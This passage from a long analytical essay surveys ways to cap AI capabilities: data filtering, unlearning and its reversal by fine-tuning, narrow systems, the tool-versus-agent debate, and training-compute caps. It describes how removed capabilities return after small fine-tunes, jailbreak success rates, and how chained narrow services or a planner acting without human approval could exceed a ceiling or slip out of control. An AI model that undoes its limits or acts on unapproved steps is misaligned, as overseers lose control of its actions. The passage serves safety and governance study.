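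In Deep Ignorance, filtering withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, or 0.055 per cent of the model's 550 billion pretraining tokens. That is about a hundred times the share at which it failed in DETER, where it seemed almost worthless. But the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to questions on a few threat-related topics, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted text from the whole of medicine. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their vocabulary and phrasing, well before it could pass an exam. In DETER, the suppressed model reached the target on PubMed long before the test ended at 0.08 per cent of pretraining, but at the end it still did worse on medical questions than the merely filtered model.

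Deep Ignorance stopped at 305 million tokens with the gap still there, while the DETER figures are the points at which the models caught up. The Deep Ignorance models were also nearly seven times as large and were trained on about 80 tokens per weight, compared with 20 for the DETER models. The two studies therefore don't show that filtering is more durable than suppression, or that restoring a capability always takes a particular share of pretraining.

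In DETER, the advantage of suppression over filtering grew with model size. Undoing suppression took 3 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering in the smallest model and 20 times as much in the largest. But relative to pretraining, both took less fine-tuning in the largest model. It was pretrained on about nine times as much text as the smallest, while the fine-tuning needed to undo suppression rose only from 0.39 to 2.09 million tokens, or from about 0.017 to 0.010 per cent of the pretraining text. For filtering alone, the share fell from about 0.006 to 0.0005 per cent. The largest model had weaker suppression than the others, so the comparison isn't quite clean. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models need proportionally less fine-tuning to catch up, probably because they learn everything faster, including what their developers left out. If this continues, the amount of pretraining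 will keep growing faster than the amount of fine-tuning needed to undo a model's limits.

A method from September 2026 goes after the learning process more directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, make use of the gates inside a model, small functions whose output hardly responds to changes when their input is strongly negative. During fine-tuning, such a gate passes back almost no gradient, so the weights behind it barely change. The researchers briefly train a disposable copy on forbidden material to find the gates that become more active. They then return to the original model and train it to keep those gates' inputs below a negative threshold τ whenever the subject comes up. The penalty on an input u is

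(u − τ)² if u is above τ, and 0 otherwise

Two further terms suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary abilities, as in other unlearning methods.

Sealing brought modest gains. In one test, Li, Wang and colleagues tried to keep models from learning facts about 20 fictional authors, then measured how much of the answers someone could extract after five passes through the material. For a model of 1 billion weights, the figure was 12.4 per cent with sealing and 16.3 per cent without. For a model of 9 billion weights, it was 92.9 per cent with sealing and 90.9 per cent without. Sealing did cut the larger model's figure to 45.1 per cent when the defenders had trained against exactly the facts the attacker used, but a real defender can't count on knowing those. The sealing was also far from complete, since it made the chosen gates only about 24 per cent less responsive in the model of 2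 billion weights where the researchers measured this.

After 125 steps of fine-tuning, the sealed model scored 34.1 per cent on the biology questions from Li, Pan and colleagues' benchmark, while the undefended model scored 65.4 per cent. But a model treated with plain RMU scored 34.8 per cent in the same test. RMU has failed under stronger attacks elsewhere, so this test was probably too mild to show how long a seal lasts.

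### Can a developer remove a skill?

Most of these experiments removed knowledge of a particular subject. Facts about a family of viruses, for example, occur in a small share of documents, and a keyword list can find most of them. But a model learns reasoning and programming from many kinds of text and uses them in nearly everything people want from it. The main objection to using removal to maintain a capability limit is that such skills may not be separable from useful ability.

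O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction to explain why filtering worked for them when other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text could make a model easier to provoke. They suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not on propensities, such as a tendency to be abusive, which need no precise knowledge. A general skill isn't a propensity, but like one, it doesn't come only from a small set of documents.

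Deleting the obvious source of a capability may not be enough to remove it either. *Position* (2026) uses the term "derived capability" for an ability that comes from certain training examples but extends well beyond them, such as a way of reasoning learned from worked solutions. A developer could confirm that a model no longer reproduces the solutions even though it still reasons that way. Filters have a similar problem. As Rathi and Radford point out, their classifier identifies text *about* medicine, whereas the ideal filter would identify text that makes a model better at medicine, and some of that text may not mention medicine.

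Some evidence against the objection shows that a developer can remove at least some skills without removing their closest neighbours. *Reveal and Release* (2025) reports an experiment that removed programming from a model and tried to preserve mathematics, although earlier work had found that the two use overlapping parts of a network. On the stricter of two tests, the model no longer solved any short programming problems at the first attempt, but it could still solve school mathematics problems. Lee and colleagues removed multiplication and division from a small model and kept addition and subtraction. After distillation, the removed operations were also slow to return.

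It is less clear that this extends to the skills of a large model. A score of zero straight after unlearning doesn't show whether the removal will last, and RMU also produces that kind of result. School mathematics is also a small part of what a programmer's reasoning can be used for. The model in the arithmetic experiment could lose multiplication because it had apparently learned it as a separate routine. A stronger reasoner that can still add could work out a product by repeated addition. A model that keeps more general ability may be able to reconstruct more of what its developer removed, and none of these experiments on small models tests that.

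Experiments that check for side effects mostly support the objection. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compared methods that remove information from image-and-text models by changing their weights. All the methods reduced general reasoning on every part of the test, although none was aimed at it. Another method, which scrambles the activations while a model reasons, often made the model repeat words such as "wait".

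In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) tried to remove dangerous knowledge without damaging closely related useful skills, for example to remove the ability to exploit a security flaw but keep the ability to repair it. The method records the activations that legitimate questions produce and allows only changes that leave the directions of those activations alone. This seemed to leave plenty of room for changes, since 95 per cent of the variation in the layers concerned took up only 8 per cent of the available dimensions. In one version, the models kept at least 99.6 per cent accuracy on the legitimate questions. But their scores on the dangerous cybersecurity questions fell only from 41.1 to 39.1 per cent in one model and from 38.4 to 31.5 per cent in another, so the method protected the useful skill largely by leaving the dangerous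 knowledge in place. A second version did better on a different measure, reducing one model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 22.5 to 3.9 per cent, though another model still complied with 23.3 per cent.

How serious the objection is depends on what the ceiling is for. Building a biological weapon takes both specialised facts and the ability to combine them, and Li, Pan and colleagues note that a model may have the facts without that ability. Removing either would help, but the facts are much easier to remove. In cybersecurity, the same knowledge is useful to attackers and defenders, so Li, Pan and colleagues suggest giving approved users the unrestricted model and everybody else the reduced one. Anthropic does something similar with Mythos and Fable, except that Fable's weights still contain everything.

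The ability to do AI research is the hardest capability to limit this way. A developer could filter machine learning papers out of the training data, but a model that programs and reasons well could still read them in its context, and customers pay for programming and reasoning. Removing those skills too would leave little worth selling as a general assistant, so a developer might do better to build the system around a single domain.

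## Systems built to be narrow

A protein-structure predictor can't plan a cyberattack, however accurate it becomes, because it takes in only sequences of amino acids and outputs only the likely positions of a protein's atoms. This kind of limit restricts which tasks a system can do without restricting how well it does them. Nobody has to find and remove the dangerous skills afterwards, because the system never learned them.

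A narrow system can still be dangerous within its own field. A very good protein model might help someone design a toxin, so a limit meant to prevent biological weapons would have to cover it anyway. Narrowness does more to address the fear that a system will escape human control. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) points out that operating independently in the world takes a wide range of skills. It also describes the main obstacle, which is that the most competent systems in any given field are currently general ones. The best models at mathematics, for example, also know about Roman history and home cooking.

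### Three proposals

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services, in which many separate systems each perform a bounded task. To design a machine, for example, one component would talk to the client, another would turn the client's wishes into technical specifications, and others would generate, simulate and score designs. No component would have the task of improving itself or pursuing a goal in the world at large. Developers could limit what information each component receives and how much it retains. A component could still have broad knowledge of the world, which a translation system may need to translate well, but it would use that knowledge only for its own task.

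Drexler sets no limit on what the services can do together. They include the service of developing new services, and Drexler writes that the "comprehensive" in the name effectively means the same as the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). The proposal restricts how developers organize capability, on the theory that a collection of specialized services is easier to test and control than a single agent that does everything.

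In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness, and argue that a system needs all three to be a dangerous agent. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals and very little ability to act. One part, the world model, would generate theories that explain the available data. The other would take a question X and a possible answer Y and output the probability of Y given X. Each question has one correct probability according to the world model, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. A real system would only approximate this. Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

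A Scientist AI could be superhuman in every science, so it is narrow only in what it does with its knowledge. A user might get around that limit by writing a short program that lists possible actions, asks the system for the probability that each will achieve some goal, carries out the most promising one and repeats. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn the system into an agent, on purpose or by accident, or could have it help design a bioweapon. They suggest that a second copy of the system could guard against this.

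Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and wants governments to prohibit systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. Developers could still build systems with one or two of these properties, but those with two, such as a smart and general "oracle" that only answers questions, would need careful management. The chapter *Engineering the future* gives AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as an example of a capable but narrow system, and an auction-bidding program as one that is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. Of the three proposals, this one sets the clearest ceiling, although enforcing it would require separate tests for each property.

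### Training on narrow data

Michaud and colleagues looked for cases where the obvious way to build a narrow system, training it only on its own subject, fails. They used artificial tasks in which each input was a string of zeros and ones. In each of four simple tasks, a network had to learn whether the number of ones in four particular positions out of 64 was odd or even, without being told which positions counted. Each simple task had its own four positions, and a composite task used all 16 together. Extra digits at the start of the string indicated which task to do.

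When the researchers trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, none had learned it after two billion examples. When they included the simple tasks, 27 of 40 learned it, usually within 200 million examples. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. This comparison gives some idea of how much harder the composite task is to learn directly, although networks don't try the possibilities one by one. A network that has already learned the simple tasks only needs to combine four results.

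This can't be the whole explanation, because 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer still learned the composite task, though more slowly, and they have no later layer in which to combine the results. Michaud and colleagues also call the task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad body of text. Their result shows that some narrow skills may require broad training, but not which ones.

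Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, tried something similar with language. They trained a model from random weights on the data they wanted a specialised model to retain, which covered either medicine or mathematics. It failed to learn even basic language and scored nearly zero. But the data consisted of instructions and answers, with about 52,000 examples in the medical set, which is far too little text to learn a language from. A model trained on every medical book and journal might do much better. It would also learn a good deal of general reasoning, so "narrow data" is less well defined for language than for proteins.

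### Cutting down a general model

A developer can instead start with a general model and prune it, which means deleting components, such as individual neurons, that the wanted task doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues measured how much removing each neuron changed the error on the wanted task, deleted the neurons that mattered least, and then briefly trained the remaining network to recover lost performance.

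If each skill had its own neurons, this would remove the unwanted skills cleanly. In the artificial task, it often didn't. The researchers trained networks on two unrelated composite skills and pruned them as hard as they could while keeping one, and a little further training often brought back part of the other. How much came back depended on the random numbers that the network had started from. They got better results by first training the network on the wanted skill with a penalty, minimising

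error on the wanted skill + λ × sum over all neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

The square root makes the penalty apply to each neuron's weights as a group, so training tends to shrink all of a neuron's weights to zero together. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. After this training, the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

They then compared pruning with distillation and with training from scratch. On a test of recognising handwritten even digits, pruning produced smaller networks from less data. It also did better with language models that had to predict Python code. But after some retraining, deleting random parts of the language model worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so pruning had apparently not isolated any separate "Python neurons". The experiment shows that pruning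 is a good way to make a Python model small, but the researchers didn't test what the pruned models could still do outside Python, so it's unclear whether they were narrow.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the prospects for narrow AI depend on what makes general models general. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, a developer should be able to transfer only the useful ones to a narrow system. If most of the model's ability comes from a single algorithm, building an equally strong narrow system could be hard. Such a system might also fail as a limit on capability, because if it contained the algorithm, making it general would take little further work.

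### Erasing everything else

Ordinary unlearning requires a list of what to remove. Sasaki and colleagues specify only what to keep. Their method has the model generate text of all kinds, on the assumption that this text reflects what it knows, and then trains it to minimise

λ × average of log p(x) over the model's own text + (1 − λ) × average of −log p(x) over the retained data

Here p(x) is the probability the model gives to a text x. The first term pushes the model towards treating every next token as equally likely, so that it can no longer produce anything sensible. The second is ordinary fine-tuning on the retained subject, and λ balances the two. When the model's output for a question is close enough to random, a program replaces it with a fixed refusal.

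When medicine was the subject retained, a model with 7 billion weights kept most of its medical ability, with its score on multiple-choice questions falling from 50.6 per cent to 47.5. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 71.3 per cent to 0.4. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, had succeeded 29.2 and 26.6 per cent of the time on two sets of harmful requests, but now almost never did. Plain unlearning of harmful examples was much less effective here, with jailbreaks succeeding about 42 per cent of the time on both sets.

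The boundary of the retained subject was blurry, though. The same model still answered 47.9 per cent of a set of easy science questions correctly, where guessing would give 25. In a smaller model that Sasaki and colleagues examined, many of the general questions it could still answer concerned biology or health. That is convenient for a medical assistant, but a ceiling on biological weapons capability would need the boundary to be sharpest in those subjects.

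The forgetting was also easy to reverse. After fine-tuning on only 400 examples of general instructions, a treated model complied with about 40 per cent of harmful requests. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that their method suppresses the harmful capabilities without fully erasing them from the weights. They recommend it only where nobody will fine-tune the model further, which excludes open-weight models. Distilling the treated model, as Lee and colleagues did after ordinary unlearning, might make the forgetting last longer.

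### Would agents outcompete tools?

Even if developers can build good narrow systems, they may not want to. The best-known argument for this comes from Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI, in this sense, provides information and leaves people to act on it, while an agent acts for itself. The argument has four premises:

1. Users want results, and advice is only a means to them.
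2. A person who has to approve each step slows the system down, and eventually makes its decisions worse.
3. A system that can choose its own actions also learns and reasons better.
4. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always refrain from acting.

Branwen concludes that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, so a world that relies on tools is highly unstable.

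Bengio and colleagues observed in early 2025 that the leading companies were turning to general-purpose agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says this is because such agents make business sense and users want them. Sales seem to support the claim about users, since by 2026 these agents were ordinary commercial products. Drexler had expected the practical incentives for building AGI agents to be "surprisingly weak", since services could supply everything people would want from one. This now looks too optimistic about breadth, because the agents companies sell run on general models. But Drexler's position allows for agents with bounded tasks, and a customer who asks an agent to fix a program is buying something close to that. Demand for agents that set their own long-term goals would be much stronger evidence against Drexler,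 and the spread of commercial agents doesn't show such demand.

The argument about delay rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If people account for a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. In Branwen's example, a person is responsible for half the delay in a trading system, so improving the software can at most double the system's speed. The person may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, human judgment helped a lot at first, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

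Drexler accepts this for fast, tactical decisions such as trading and missile defence, but not for strategy. He argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader can choose among them quickly. This is convincing when one decision governs months of work, but less so when an agent makes hundreds of small choices in an afternoon of programming, and much of the demand for agents is for work like this.

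The argument's most original claim is that agents are also more intelligent. A system that chooses which examples to learn from can need far fewer of them. In some toy problems, the number needed to reduce the error to ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε), or from about a thousand to about ten for an error of 0.001. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but became superhuman only by playing against itself. Branwen adds that systems do better if they can decide how long to compute and when to consult outside tools.

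AlphaGo is an awkward example for extending this argument to breadth, because it remained a Go program throughout. Its actions during training were Go moves, and the result was the kind of capable, narrow system that Aguirre would permit. Drexler makes a related distinction between learning and competence: the process that develops a system can explore and choose freely, while the finished product does one stable task. This distinction addresses Branwen's case about training but not his case about tools and computing time, since choosing those well helps while the finished system is working.

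The premise that an agent can always act like a tool is nearly true by definition, but Branwen adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful and enough time for its exploration to pay off. The premise also concerns only performance. An agent may expose its owner to more accidents, lawsuits or loss of trust, and Branwen concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop adoption, though "the pressure will always be there". Drexler doesn't expect services alone to hold back agents either. So many people want to build AGI that Drexler thinks somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it.

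### When narrow services are joined

Suppose a ceiling prohibits any system that can complete a certain dangerous project unaided more than 10 per cent of the time. The project has four stages, and four companies each sell a service that performs one stage with a 90 per cent success rate and can do nothing else. Each service completes the whole project 0 per cent of the time, so all of them pass. Now someone adds a planner, a language model that divides up the project, calls the services in order and passes the result of each to the next. If each of the three handoffs works with probability *q*, and failures are independent, the joined system succeeds with probability

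0.9⁴ × *q*³

A planner that gets half its handoffs right gives a success rate of about 8 per cent, still below the ceiling, and one that gets 95 per cent right gives about 56 per cent. The system exceeds the ceiling when *q* reaches about 0.53, although none of the four services has changed and the planner can't perform any of the stages by itself. Repeated attempts would let an even less accurate planner exceed it.

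If the ceiling is meant to prevent misuse, the planner may not be necessary. A person who could never have done the four stages alone might manage the three handoffs, and then the services together exceed the ceiling as soon as they are all on the market. If the ceiling is meant to prevent loss of control, a person managing the handoffs is a safeguard, and the system exceeds the ceiling when the planner starts carrying out steps that nobody has approved. *Tools want to become agents* describes one way this could happen. The owner asks a tool only for the best plan, but the AI itself is one of the owner's most useful resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

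A ceiling on generality is harder to set, because each added service makes the system broader. Drexler acknowledges that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. The clearest change comes when the planner can order new services to fill any gaps it finds, as Drexler's model allows. After that, tests of the existing services can't establish a limit on what the whole system can do. Testing every combination becomes infeasible long before then, since 30 services can form more than a billion different sets.

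Drexler suggests watching which services a system calls. A system that organises food production would normally use services for cooking and delivery, so a request for help synthesising a neurotoxin should raise an alarm. This could work well for an operator who sees all the calls, but in the example above, each of the four companies sees only its own stage, which may look innocent.

Aguirre would permit a composite system that is highly general and highly capable as a whole, provided that no component comes close to AGI and people keep strict control. The ceiling then depends mostly on the human approvals, which Branwen expects competition to remove. If each of the four services in the example takes one minute and a person takes half an hour to approve each of the three handoffs, the project takes 94 minutes with the approvals and 4 minutes without them.

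Aguirre doesn't rely on companies to give up a saving like that voluntarily. The essay proposes strict liability for anyone who develops a system with all three properties, so they would have to pay for any harm it caused even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would be protected from this liability. The essay also proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, enforced partly by the chips themselves.

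## Capping the computation used for training

A cap like Aguirre's doesn't require anyone to judge how general or autonomous a system is. It limits the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model. By a common rule of thumb,

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens each, that comes to about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP.

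More computation usually produces a more capable model, because developers can use it to train a model with more weights, on more text, or both. But as MIRI notes, a model with better data and algorithms can beat one that used more computation. Computation is still easier to inspect, partly because so few firms can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory, TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced logic, and ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

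Governments already use computation thresholds, though not to prohibit anything. The EU's AI Act places extra duties, such as assessing systemic risks, on developers who use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a general-purpose model. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above a threshold, until another order revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that both relied on developers' own figures. A tamper-resistant counter inside each chip would provide better evidence, but the paper cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to 4 years, and getting it into enough chips would take another 4 years.

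### Where to draw the line

Proposals to prohibit large training runs set limits that differ by a factor of 1,000. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, as did MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in other plans, including *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (2025), which Miotti co-wrote.

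| Proposal | Prohibited above (FLOP) | Regulated or monitored above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁴ | 10²² |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵ | none given |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |

*A Narrow Path* also limits computing clusters to 10¹⁹ operations per second. A cluster at that speed would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the speed limit would usually matter more. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, which cuts the time to about four months.

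The dangerous amount of computation is unknown, and MIRI chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP mostly because it thinks setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. It also expects any agreement to take a year or two to come into effect, and by then a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a better model than it does now. MIRI still describes the limit as a gamble that nobody could build a superintelligence with that much computation and the methods and data available when the agreement begins.

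A run of this size costs about a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, took four or five times as much computation. The draft would let people keep using existing models, even those above the cap, and train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. Developers would need advance approval for new runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and monitors would probably check that they used only methods from before the agreement. MIRI set the lower threshold high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, but it would still apply to some safety research, such as the *Deep Ignorance* models, which are slightly above it.

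A low cap is harder to police because fewer chips are needed to exceed it. An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its rated speed. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot data centres with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s or more. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would take over three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but only 28 hours to reach 10²⁴. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment. They could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months, or eight if they ran at half their rated speed, as Scher and colleagues assume when estimating costs. MIRI knows that a higher cap would be easier to monitor but gives this little weight.

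### How a fixed cap loosens

Suppose that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, a run at a fixed cap *C* will produce a model as good as one that would at the start have taken

*C* × *g*ᵗ

If the best models at the start took *F*, a run at the cap matches them when *C* × *g*ᵗ = *F*, which happens after

*t* = log(*F*/*C*) / log(*g*) years

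In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated that the leading models of 2025 used 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs have grown about fivefold per year. If the upper estimate is extended by one year at that rate, the largest current runs would use about 500 times as much computation as a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow. The table shows how long this 500-fold gap would last at three rates of improvement, and how often the parties would have to halve the cap to keep the permitted capability constant.

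| Yearly improvement *g* | Years until a run at the cap matches today's best models | Months in which the cap must halve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

If the danger lies somewhere above today's best models, as MIRI believes, the cap would delay it for somewhat longer than this. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is already above current training runs. At *g* = 10, a cap of 10²⁴ would admit today's best models after 2.7 years. By then, a cap of 10²⁷ would admit models that would now take 1,000 times as much computation as the largest runs.

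Most drafts allow the cap to be changed. Miotti would have the parties review it at least once a year, and expects it to fall. A cap set at exactly the tolerable level would be three times too high a year later if *g* = 3, and 60 times too high if *g* = 60. To keep the cap from becoming too high before the next review, the parties would have to set it at 1/*g* of the tolerable level, which requires knowing *g* in advance. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the cap whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less computation than any earlier model. This would rely on measurement instead of a forecast of *g*, but the cap would always be slightly out of date.

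Compute caps and thresholds have tended to rise. The cap in *A Narrow Path* is 1,000 times the one Miotti proposed in 2023, although better training methods alone were a reason to lower it. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. That makes sense if the threshold is meant to single out the largest current models, since those keep growing. But a cap meant to limit capability has to fall as methods improve, and developers who have just bought more chips will probably resist lowering it.

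The parties also can't lower the cap indefinitely. At *g* = 10, holding capability constant would require lowering the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in two years. MIRI's draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that governing AI through computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were eventually enough to train a dangerous model.

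### How fast methods improve

Newer estimates have not narrowed Barnett's range of 3 to 60 much. The usual figure of about 3 times a year corresponds to the 8-month halving time in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. The published paper gives a 90 per cent interval of around 2 to 22 months, or a yearly improvement of between 1.5 and 64 times. This interval is wider than the one Carlsmith cites.

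The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several levels of capability, the paper fits a line to the models that reached that level with less computation than any earlier model. The slope shows how fast the least computation used to reach the level fell. A weighted average of the slopes is about a 60-fold reduction per year, and the median is 16-fold. The paper's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

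Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives 10 times per year as its best guess for how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. It explains that the estimates are poor because companies often don't disclose how much computation they used, benchmarks stop being informative after a few years, and many trend lines are based on a handful of models. One such line implied an improvement of 30,000 times in a year. Other sources from 2026 give lower figures. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a range of 2 to 6, and *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate of about 6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses 3.2, based on how fast the price of running open-weight models has fallen, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

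The estimates vary partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure of 60 describes how fast developers catch up with a level that somebody has already reached, which is easier than going beyond it, partly because they can train on a stronger model's output. Under a cap, developers could keep learning from the strong models that already existed, but once they matched those, they would have no stronger model to learn from. A cap might therefore loosen quickly until permitted models reached the old frontier, and more slowly after that.

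Needing less computation for the same capability is different from getting more capability from the same computation, and a fixed cap loosens through the second kind of gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to measure both directly but had few models to work with. The two measurements give the same *g* only if a new method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, and there is now some evidence that the most important methods don't.

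### Whether a cap slows the methods too

Researchers need computation to try out new methods, so a cap might reduce *g* itself. To test this, Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in two open-weight model families, Llama and DeepSeek, and used the original papers to estimate how much computation each one took to develop. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, or 1/25,000 of MIRI's cap. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible amount, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be checked without training a whole model.

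Barnett then found that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations with only eight H100s, or with only as much computation as it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. These limits are far stricter than any of the proposals above.

The estimates leave out failed experiments and most later testing at larger scale, so real limits might harm research more than estimated. But researchers who had less computation would have used it more carefully. Among innovations that took a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold per year. If that continues, the typical such innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might then slow progress.

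Counting innovations doesn't show how much computation each one saves, or at what scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the roughly 22,000-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its newer components with older ones, one at a time. Most of the newer components saved less than half the computation. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, reduced computation by less than a factor of 10 at that scale. Including innovations they hadn't tested, the total reduction was still less than a factor of 100.

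Gundlach and colleagues then compared designs in training runs of different sizes. Epoch AI reads their results as showing that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. The advantage kept growing in larger runs. Another large gain came from a better rule for dividing training computation between more weights and more text, which also matters more in larger runs. When the researchers extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, these two changes accounted for 88 per cent of the explained improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale.

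If this is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas came from using a few ideas with more and more computation, and a cap would stop that. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, calculates that between 2017 and 2025 methods improved by a factor of 21,400 along the historical path of growing training runs, but by a factor of only 155 for runs that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Under a cap, efficiency would then double every 13 months instead of every 7, and a 500-fold gap would last 9.7 years, compared with 5.7 at *g* = 3. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than earlier estimates implied, and that there is less need to ban research on algorithms alongside it.

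The figure of 9.7 years may be too optimistic. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at no more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, while a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow training runs about a million times larger than their largest experiments. They also studied only pretraining. Epoch AI thinks that better data explains much of the recent progress, and notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation. A cap on the size of a training run would do little to prevent either kind of improvement.

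Barnett's and Gundlach's results are compatible. Researchers could invent the transformer on one machine, but getting most of its benefit took enormous training runs. A cap would probably do little to prevent new inventions, but more to limit their benefit while it lasts.

### Overhang

When a cap ends or a party breaks it, the chips and methods that have accumulated under it become available at once. Overhang is the gap between what the cap allows and what those chips and methods could already produce. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 per year and investment in hardware by a factor of 2.5. With better algorithms included, it estimates that effective computation grows about tenfold per year. If the parties held capability constant for three years while this growth continued, somebody could then train a model with about 1,000 times the effective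 computation used for the last permitted one.

Investment might slow if nobody could use new chips for larger training runs. If investment stopped growing and algorithms improved threefold per year, the factor after three years would be about 90. But companies also need chips to serve customers, so they would still have plenty of reason to buy them under a cap on training alone.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how growth in computation affects an agreement between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower catches up in 12 months. If both pause while their computation keeps doubling every six months, a follower that starts cheating two years into the pause catches up in only 5.7 months. Gan assumes that quadrupling research computation only doubles the speed of research, which keeps this time from shrinking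 faster. These inputs are illustrative, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on their exact values. The longer both sides comply, the less warning each would have of a defection.

Gains that depend on scale make the overhang harder to estimate. Forethought points out that a method giving a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain in a much larger run. Researchers working under a cap could find such a method, measure a modest gain, and not learn how large it could become until somebody exceeded the cap.

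The parties could reduce the overhang by also limiting chip production, a measure that both Scher and colleagues and Al Ramiah and colleagues include. They would give up more than under a training cap alone, because limiting chip production would also restrict the use of permitted models.

### Training spread over many sites

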